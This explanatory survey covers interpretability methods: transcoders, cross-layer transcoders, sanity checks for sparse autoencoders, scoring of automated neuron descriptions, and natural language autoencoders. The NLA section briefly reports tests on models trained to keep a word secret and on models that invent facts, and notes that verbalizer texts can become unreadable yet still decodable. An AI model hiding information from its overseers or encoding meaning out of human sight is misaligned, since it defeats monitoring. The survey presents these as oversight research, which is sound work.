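Shabalin and Piotrowski used derivatives to test the open transcoders in which they had found copies of single neurons. They measure similarity by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They count a feature as a copy, or neuron feature, if its encoder and decoder both have a similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. A neuron in these models can have positive or negative activity, so they count each neuron as two possible matches.

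Each active feature adds a matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, the outer product of its decoder and encoder vectors. We can sum these matrices separately for the neuron features and for all the others, then compare each sum with the layer's own Jacobian, again by cosine similarity, taken over all entries. For the rival in the three-point example, the similarity would be 0.71.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored just as high, while all the remaining features together scored only about 0.05. Results were similar in other layers. In late layers, the most active neurons of the original MLP did as well as the transcoder or better, with no additional training.

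Retraining gave further evidence, because a feature that describes the layer's mechanism ought to turn up again when someone repeats the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 (about 2%) recurred, and about half of these were neuron features.

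They also tried starting the encoder at the neurons' own directions instead of random ones. Training reached the same loss sooner, but 92% of features now had an encoder with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Because two very different sets of features reached the same loss, the loss can't be used to tell which set is closer to what the layer does.

For at least one task, the model's behaviour also depended on neuron features. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the corresponding neuron features in open transcoders, and removing these features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Features less closely aligned with the neurons wrote to the same part of the output but had no strong effects.

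The other features may still be useful. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best matched each phrase was active on it 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active, and transcoder features combining two to four neurons isolated the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such concepts as separate units.

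Their derivative test is also limited to small changes around inputs the model has already received, and they did not check whether larger interventions on the features have the predicted effects. Olah's argument about shared neurons implies that even a good sparse transcoder would score well below 1. The contrast between 0.3 and 0.05 is harder to explain away, because both figures come from the same transcoder and layer.

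### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom to compute a layer's output differently from the target network, because its features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests for this problem on a tiny network with hand-set weights, so that the true computation is known. The network receives four true-or-false values, a, b, c and d, and computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer computes intermediate results for each pair, and the second combines them.

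The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with each feature recognising certain combinations of the four values and writing the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph drawn from this CLT shows the inputs leading directly to the answer, but the real network no longer produces the answer when the connection between its two layers is cut. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network did find second-layer features that read the intermediate results.

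The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It commonly depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. For a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4, or 2, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4. The same reduction in the penalty favoured the rival at (1, 1).

Evidence from real language models is more tentative. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The two methods also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. With ordinary transcoders, the prediction appeared to come from general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with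 features for words about selling. The CLT graph contained no such verb features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This result favours the ordinary transcoders' account, though nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and the CLT's account of this passage could be correct. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related preliminary finding from two open CLTs that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

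In the 16-input network, the outputs agree on every input, so comparing them cannot reveal the shortcut. The skipped step still matters when the question is about the steps themselves, for example whether a model works through a sum or looks up the answer, and when someone plans to change the model partway through its computation.

### Random networks and random features

An SAE does not model a layer's mechanism. For an SAE, the source premise requires its features to reflect something the target has learned, not just regularities of the text or the fitting procedure. Researchers have tested this by replacing parts of the setup with random numbers and checking whether the usual scores drop.

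In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the target network, using open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight with noise that had the original weights' mean and variance, and in others they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used Pythia models from before the first training step. None of these networks can predict text. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector each time it occurred.

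They then trained an SAE on each version and scored how easy its features were to interpret. A language model read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. Using only this description, it then had to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones on which the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, however, the trained network scored noticeably higher.

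SAEs probably score well on random networks because a random network still preserves much of its input. The word "cat" enters as the same embedding each time and comes out of the random layers as a recognisable pattern, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat" that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues point out that such features may accurately describe the little that a random network does. The problem is that the scores are just as high when the network has learned nothing.

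Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones. In the trained model, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained target and randomised the SAE. In each of their three baselines, training could adjust only part of the SAE freely:

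- a frozen decoder, in which the vectors that features add stay random
- a frozen encoder, in which the directions that activate features stay random and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each vector may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of text, and report the following comparison.

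| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are only partly random. Each leaves the other half of the SAE free to adapt, and a unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. The comparison shows that these four scores would barely change if many trained SAE features were arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the features are arbitrary.

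In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data so that they could compare learned features with the true ones. They generated activations of 100 numbers by adding about 20 vectors at a time from a fixed set of 3,200, the true features, then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active. When all true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these three closely matched (a similarity above 0.8) only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the 20 largest values for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best design then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Squared error depends mainly on common features,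 so an SAE can miss a rare one with little effect on the variance it explains.

### A language model whose features are known

Artificial vectors differ from language, and the true features of an ordinary language model are unknown. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to get around this by training a small, five-layer model that writes simple stories and whose neurons they could treat as the true features. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active may contribute at any token, so its output is always a sum of 8 known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. They scored 0.866 on an automated test, compared with 0.605 for a comparable ordinary model and 0.5 for guessing.

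Three researchers who had also worked on the random baselines trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with 8 active, matching the layer. For each neuron in the layer, the researchers then looked for the learned feature that added the most similar vector to the output.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

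The transcoder did better than the SAE even though it has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, while the SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild. The researchers think the harder task leaves less room for convenient but wrong features. When they changed the number of active features or the way of choosing them, the transcoder's similarity was still at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every variation.

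This is the best evidence so far that learning a layer's computation brings a companion closer to the layer's own parts, but the match is still partial. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so for a vector at the average, only half of its squared length lies along the best-matching learned feature. For the SAE's 0.465, the share is about a fifth. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of roughly 0.24. It isn't clear from the averages whether most neurons were recovered moderately well or some almost perfectly and others not at all. Either way, recovery was incomplete even though the transcoder's prediction error was only 1% and it had the right number of features and the right number active, neither of which is known for an ordinary model.

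A second experiment with the same network suggests that an ordinary model's neurons are also less useful as a standard for checking transcoder features. The researchers trained a conventional MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which it did with an error of 7.8%. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One was active for body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again" and expressions of time. If ordinary layers resemble this one, a transcoder feature that copies a neuron matches the layer's mechanism but is hard for a person to interpret.

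## Predicting a neuron's activity from a written description

In a neuron simulator, the written description is the readable bottleneck. The language model that predicts the activations receives no other information about the neuron, so if the description is wrong, the predictions should be wrong too. SAEs and transcoders instead predict activations from features, without using the labels people give those features, so a wrong label doesn't affect their scores.

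Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the descriptions and simulated the neurons from them.

### From description to score

The first step is to find text that activates the neuron. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4 was then given the five excerpts on which a given neuron was most active, with the activation beside each token, and wrote a short description such as "days of the week".

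A second copy of GPT-4 then received only this description and some new excerpts, and predicted the activation on each token as a number from 0 to 10. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so the prediction can be an average of the answers, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 70% to 8 and 30% to 6, the prediction is 7.4.

The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p over all tokens:

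r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose a neuron is active only on words for cats, but its description is "words for animals".

| | The | cat | chased | the | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 1 and 4. The numerator is 30 and the two sums in the denominator are 20 and 120, so r is 30/√2400, or about 0.61. If the sentence had been "The cat chased the ball", the same wrong description would have scored a perfect 1.

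Correlation does not depend on scale, so halving all the predictions would leave the score unchanged. This makes correlation a more lenient measure than the FVE. The squared error in the table is 125, more than six times the error of always predicting the mean. The FVE would rise to r², about 0.37 here, only after the best possible rescaling. Likewise, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an FVE of at most 0.64, and a correlation of 0.16 to less than 0.03.

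The choice of test excerpts also affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. The usual solution is "top-and-random" scoring, which uses five excerpts on which the neuron is very active and five random ones.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 MLP neurons in the model's 48 layers. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 in a random sample of 400 neurons. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger target models.

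Changing the prompt did little to help. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of showing the excerpts to GPT-4, using a weaker model as the simulator. Random neurons scored about 0.12 on average with every prompt, including the original.

One likely cause is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for directions in activation space that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), gives an average score of 0.718 for the directions found in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But because the procedure adjusts each direction to match its description, a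 high score is weak evidence that the target model uses that direction.

Bills and colleagues anticipated two of the premises at issue here. A description might help the simulator for reasons that a human reader would miss, so they checked that people also preferred the descriptions that scored well. They also proposed a stricter measure, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the target's next-token probabilities change:

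ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

The ablation score has the same form as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), but measures the error in the model's behaviour when the neuron's real activations are replaced with the predicted ones. Because this takes far more compute, "Language models can explain neurons in language models" mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

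### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They read each as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit the description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit the description.

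The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of what activated the neurons. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in another sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, but GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from only the strongest activations. This could explain many of the false negatives, but not the false positives, where the neuron was not active at all.

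Descriptions with these errors can still score highly because of how top-and-random scoring selects its excerpts. Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test. The top excerpts all contain "2000", and if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding it among five random ones is about 0.5%. One of OpenAI's researchers had noticed during the project that the descriptions were too broad.

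Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, confirmed that the problem comes from the sampling, not the correlation. They took units with known concepts, randomly doubled the number of inputs labelled as containing the concept, and checked whether the score fell, as it should for a description that is too broad. Full-dataset correlation fell for 99.9% of the units, but top-and-random correlation fell for only 60%. Full-dataset correlation was also the best of their measures at identifying the correct description. However, it requires predictions for much more text, which takes a lot of computation when a language model makes them.

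Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tested whether neurons affect the target model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but set one neuron to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect. The model may spread each concept over many neurons, so they also changed large groups of neurons together. When they chose the group by its descriptions, the effect on most tasks was about the same as for a random group of equal size. Groups chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test prompts had a much larger effect, which shows that the neurons did carry the information but the descriptions were poor at identifying which ones.

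Some descriptions are also too vague to test. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. A simulator's predictions depend on how it interprets the description, and a person may interpret it differently.

### How much of the score comes from the description

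A simulator could also score well without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. The example could include a second five-word sentence on which the cat neuron is never active. A rule that predicts 1 for every word of the first sentence and 0 for every word of the second would then have a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, although it doesn't distinguish "cat" from "the" within a sentence.

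Chen found that predicting 1 throughout each neuron's five most activating excerpts and 0 elsewhere beats GPT-4 on OpenAI's data, where the files list those five excerpts first. This rule scores an average of 0.227 on the 400 sampled neurons, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used the rule because it didn't know the order of the excerpts, and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. Still, a score of 0.2 can come entirely from distinguishing active excerpts from random ones.

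Chen separates the two contributions with an exact formula:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

The first term comes from ranking tokens within an excerpt and the second from ranking whole excerpts. r_w is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the two-sentence example, η is 1/3, so a rule that ignores the individual words can score at most 1/3.

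Chen then tested simulators on 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, using passages cut at random points so that a token's position could not help predict activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So these simulators do use the descriptions, and shuffling is an easy way to check.

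Scores for individual units are much less reliable than averages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring of about 250 SAE features in each of two language models and measured how much of the variation came from lasting differences between features. That share was 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other when they only paraphrased the descriptions, but about zero for both when they drew new random examples. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Researchers who use these scores to choose features for closer study may therefore be choosing almost at random.

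### Putting the predicted activations back into the model

Correlation ignores scale and top-and-random scoring misses false positives, but running the target network on the predicted activations exposes both errors. The research group EleutherAI tried this with an SAE for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE has about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active on a token. A language model replaced the SAE's encoder and predicted the features' activations from their descriptions. The SAE's decoder turned these predictions into a vector, which replaced the original activation in Gemma. Even the SAE's own reconstruction makes Gemma's predictions worse, so EleutherAI treated Gemma's performance with that reconstruction as the best achievable result.

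Simulating the whole encoder almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance. EleutherAI then tested separately whether the simulator could find the active features, recognise the inactive ones and predict how strongly features activated.

Llama-3.1-8B recognised 42% of the active features from their descriptions, and a model almost nine times as large recognised 44%. Telling the simulator how well each description had scored in earlier tests raised the figure to 58%. A simulator can miss half of the active features without ruining the predictions, because the strongest features matter most. When EleutherAI kept only the strongest 20% of the active features, with their true values, Gemma's predictions were roughly as close to its original predictions as with the full SAE. The simulator found most of the strong features, and Gemma could still write coherent text when the simulator had only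 active features to judge and the true values were filled in. But when the simulator missed some of the strongest features, Gemma's predictions could become useless.

The simulator also predicted activation strength poorly. Even for features known to be active, its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real values.

The inactive features caused the most trouble. The simulator correctly classified about 90% of them, but the remaining 10% amounted to 13,000 features wrongly classified as active, compared with 50 that really were active. If all the features' decoder vectors were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the sum of the 13,000 wrong ones would be about 16 times as long as the sum of the 50 right ones. EleutherAI estimates that a simulator would have to classify at least 99.9% of the inactive features correctly, which would still leave 131 false positives.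 EleutherAI also tried accepting only predictions with over 99.9% confidence, but the roughly 170 features that remained almost never included a truly active one.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which simulated values replaced the features of a transcoder in a Pythia model. A correction gave the predictions the same overall distribution as real activations. With every feature simulated, the model's loss matched that of a Pythia model trained on only 10–15% of the full training text. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss by about as much, and always predicting "inactive", whatever the description, would have been only slightly worse than using the simulator. Without the correction, the loss was close to that of a model with hardly any training.

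These experiments require more accurate descriptions than most uses do. A researcher who reads a label to form a hypothesis can tolerate errors that would ruin a simulation of 131,000 features at once. But the experiments show that the current descriptions are not a complete account of even one layer.

### One unit across many inputs

Even with a perfect simulator, a description such as "days of the week" only summarises what activates one unit across many texts. To learn what the target network represents at "mice" in a sentence about a cat, someone would have to find every unit active there, read all their descriptions and work out what they mean together. For EleutherAI's SAE, they would have to read about 50 descriptions for a single token at a single layer. Labels for cats, mice and chasing would still not specify which animal was chasing the other. A natural language autoencoder instead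 describes the whole activation on one particular input.

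## Turning an activation into text and back

In the neuron experiments, GPT-4 wrote a description and a simulator produced a score for it, but the score was not used to train GPT-4. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses the score to train both the verbalizer, which writes the description, and the reconstructor, which predicts the activation from it. The verbalizer never receives the passage the target model was processing, so whatever it writes about the passage must come from the activation or from guesswork.

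*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the setup as three copies of the same language model. One copy is frozen and supplies the activations, and the other two are trained as the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

### From activation to text

Researchers first choose a layer of the target. For Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly chose one about two-thirds of the way through. Researchers then record that layer's activation at some token position and scale it to a length of 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size. In the sentence about the cat, the activation (0.8, 0, 0.3) at "mice" becomes roughly (0.94, 0, 0.35).

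The verbalizer is a complete copy of the target with a fixed prompt. The prompt describes it as "a meticulous AI researcher" and includes a request for four or five short snippets of text describing a vector. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt. It fits there because the residual stream starts out as an embedding and has the same number of entries at every layer. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same activation can produce different texts.

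The first layers of the verbalizer have only processed embeddings, and an activation from deep inside the network is a different kind of vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it helps to multiply the activation by a large constant before inserting it. They suspect, but have not carefully studied, that what the early layers add is small compared with the scaled vector, so the vector stays almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use it.

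To choose the constant, they trained two verbalizers for each of several values, one on correct pairs of activations and texts and the other on randomly matched pairs. The best constant is the one for which correct pairs improve performance most over random pairs, since a verbalizer that ignored its activation would do equally badly on both. A simple rule, setting the constant to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, gives similar results. In informal tests, a small trained transformation worked slightly better than a constant.

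### From text to activation

The reconstructor is a copy of the target that ends at the chosen layer, so it has fewer parameters than the verbalizer. *NLA Models*, a collection of released NLAs, lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama-3.3-70B, the verbalizer has 71 billion and the reconstructor 47 billion.

The reconstructor receives the description inside another fixed prompt, which introduces it as a text to be summarised. A trained affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, converts the activation at the last token of that prompt into the prediction. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is needed because its input and the target lie in different regions of activation space. The input is the layer's state after a prompt containing a description, while the target is the same layer's state in the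 middle of the original passage.

An NLA of this kind covers a single layer, so it may miss what the target represents at other layers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, although the reconstructor still predicted only layer 24. They had noticed that, for six models trained to keep a word secret, the ordinary NLA revealed the word more reliably from earlier layers than from layer 24, its training layer. The 28-layer version did better on these models.

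### The loss, and why it can't reach the verbalizer directly

Let h be an activation, z a text that the verbalizer V writes for it, and R(z) the reconstructor's prediction. Training minimises the average squared error over many activations and many texts:

loss = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(z | h)

This loss tests only the accuracy premise. It does not require z to be true or written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that z need not even be related in meaning to the activation.

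Networks usually learn by gradients. In an SAE, we can calculate how a tiny change in any encoder weight would change the feature values, then the reconstruction, and then the error. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. In an NLA, we can't calculate this for the verbalizer's weights, because the verbalizer's output is sampled text.

The error on a text the verbalizer has written gives no direction in which to move its weights, because text can't change by a tiny amount. Suppose the verbalizer writes "singular subject" 40% of the time, which leads to a squared error of 0.2, and "plural subject" the rest of the time, which leads to 0.6. A tiny change in its weights might raise the 40% to 41%, but if it has just written "plural subject", the text and its error stay the same.

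The average error does change smoothly. At 40% it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44, and at 41% it is 0.436. Reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards for whole attempts, works with this average. If the reward r is the negative squared error, a standard identity gives

gradient of E[r] = E[r · gradient of log V(z | h)]

We can estimate the right-hand side by sampling some texts, scoring them and calculating how the verbalizer's weights affect the probability of each, without differentiating through the text or the reconstructor. The estimate is noisy because a few samples only roughly approximate an average over all possible texts.

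### One training step

A training step consists of the following operations.

1. Run the target on ordinary text and collect a batch of activations.
2. Have the verbalizer write several texts for each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor predict an activation from each text, and compute the squared error.
4. Adjust the verbalizer so that texts with lower errors become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its predictions from these same texts come closer to the true activations.

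Bazzani and Mossing used 256 activations per step and eight texts of at most 150 tokens for each activation, so their 500 steps involved about a million texts.

For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues carry out the fourth operation with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each text only with others written for the same activation. Some activations are easier to predict than others, and a mediocre description of an easy one may have a lower error than an excellent description of a hard one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the text's advantage. Here is an invented group of four texts for the activation at "mice":

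| Text | Squared error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, a cat; verb comes next | 0.2 | 1.26 |
| Sentence about mice; verb comes next | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Story about a dog chasing a ball | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| List of farm animals | 0.6 | −1.26 |

The update makes the first two texts more likely and the last two less likely, in proportion to their advantages. It applies equally to every token in a text, so if the first text had also included the false claim that the sentence came from a nursery rhyme, that claim would have become more likely too. Over many groups, a phrase that has no effect on the reconstruction will appear about equally often in good and bad texts, so the increases and decreases in its likelihood will roughly cancel.

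A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point V₀:

objective = E[r] − β · KL, where KL = E[log (V(z | h) / V₀(z | h))]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the verbalizer assigns the same probabilities as it did at the start, and grows as it assigns more probability to texts that were unlikely then. A text that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, about 0.69. Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01. The starting point is the verbalizer after a first round of supervised training, which taught it a certain style, so a change of style increases the divergence.

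Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a logarithmic version of the reward, because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B were far longer than the rest and produced enormous errors. Scaling all activations to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal tests without the logarithm, training took longer and one group of scores was slightly lower, but the texts were substantially better written at the same FVE.

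The fifth operation is ordinary regression, with the texts as inputs and the true activations as targets. Gradients work here because the text is the reconstructor's input, and the reconstructor's output changes smoothly with its weights. Both networks are updated at the same time, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor, which scores its texts, as fixed. Over many steps, however, the reconstructor adapts to those texts. If the verbalizer develops a peculiar habit of wording, the reconstructor can learn what the habit indicates, whether or not a person could.

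### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried training from plain copies of the target. Training was unstable because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of an embedding, so it wrote nonsense. They now begin with supervised training, called the warm start, on activations paired with suitable texts. No collection of such pairs exists, because nobody knows what an activation means, so they have another model write the texts.

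The designers cut off ordinary passages at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and give each shortened passage to Claude Opus 4.5. In the prompt, they explain that a language model has to predict what comes next, and they ask for the four or five most important features it would use. They tell Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the passage ends, and to describe the final words in the last feature. They say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They ask for an imagined account of a model's processing rather than a plain summary because the verbalizer will later have to write similar accounts.

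In their example, a passage on Korean history breaks off in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude writes that the name of the dynasty has to be completed, that the passage is written as a formal chronicle, and that the story is moving to a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer then learns to write this text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the text. Bazzani and Mossing used five positions in each of 100,000 web documents, which gave half a million pairs.

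Claude writes from the passage and never receives the activation, so its text may contain details that the activation lacks. A verbalizer trained to produce those details has to learn to guess. Training on Claude's text also gives the NLA Claude's ideas about what matters to a language model before it has reconstructed anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not examine closely. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly web-like text, because Claude might respond to chats by speculating about what the assistant character was thinking. Experiments with deliberately false texts in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* confirm that the starting texts matter.

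The warm start typically produces an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. It also sets the style of the texts, which still have Claude's short paragraphs under topic headings after reinforcement learning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left the warm start out of some early runs, the texts became garbled while the FVE went up. This is the clearest evidence that the loss alone doesn't keep the descriptions readable.

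### Accuracy and cost

In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

NLAs for various open models have reached similar values. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports about 0.75 for NLAs retrained on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. kitft, in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the page of the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer that Anthropic's team released with its paper, gives 0.752, measured on the training data, half of which were chats and half web text. ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, reports 0.78 for a larger Qwen model after 800 steps. In three cases there are figures from both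 before and after the reinforcement learning:

| Target | After the warm start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (ceselder) | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (*How robust are natural language autoencoders*) | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The 0.61 in the last row probably measures how well the reconstructor did with Claude's texts, not the verbalizer's. Claude could draw on the whole passage, so the gain from reinforcement learning may be larger than the 0.09 difference. That run also used only a fifth of the usual number of documents, which the authors think explains why it ended below 0.75.

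These figures show that a short English text can carry most of the variance of a vector with thousands of entries. Between a fifth and two fifths of the variance is missing, and we can't tell from the FVE which information was lost.

Training and using an NLA both take a lot of computing power. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 graphics processors each, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. The trained verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read much longer transcripts in full, and they rule out applying an NLA to every token that a large model produces during its own training. SAEs and probes, which don't generate text, might need little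 enough computing for that. An NLA trained on one version of a model seems to work on later versions, which could reduce retraining, although the designers haven't tested this carefully.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the work of reading activations by averaging those of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and having the verbalizer describe the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. The secret words in their test models showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's reply, and descriptions contained them less often as the averaging window widened. When a model had invented a fact, descriptions of any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. Averaging over the passage made the invention easier to detect, until the window became wider than the passage.

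### Earlier and independent versions

Several people arrived at this design separately. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture, which they called a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente devised the Anthropic version while he was in the company's fellowship programme. Roger later advised that project, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the 2023 proposal in their acknowledgements.

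In March 2026, two months before Anthropic published its paper, Slava Chalnev described his own version in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report on a forum. "Cycle-consistent" refers to a check on translations, in which translating a sentence into another language and back should roughly recover the original. Chalnev built on the existing design of activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about an activation.

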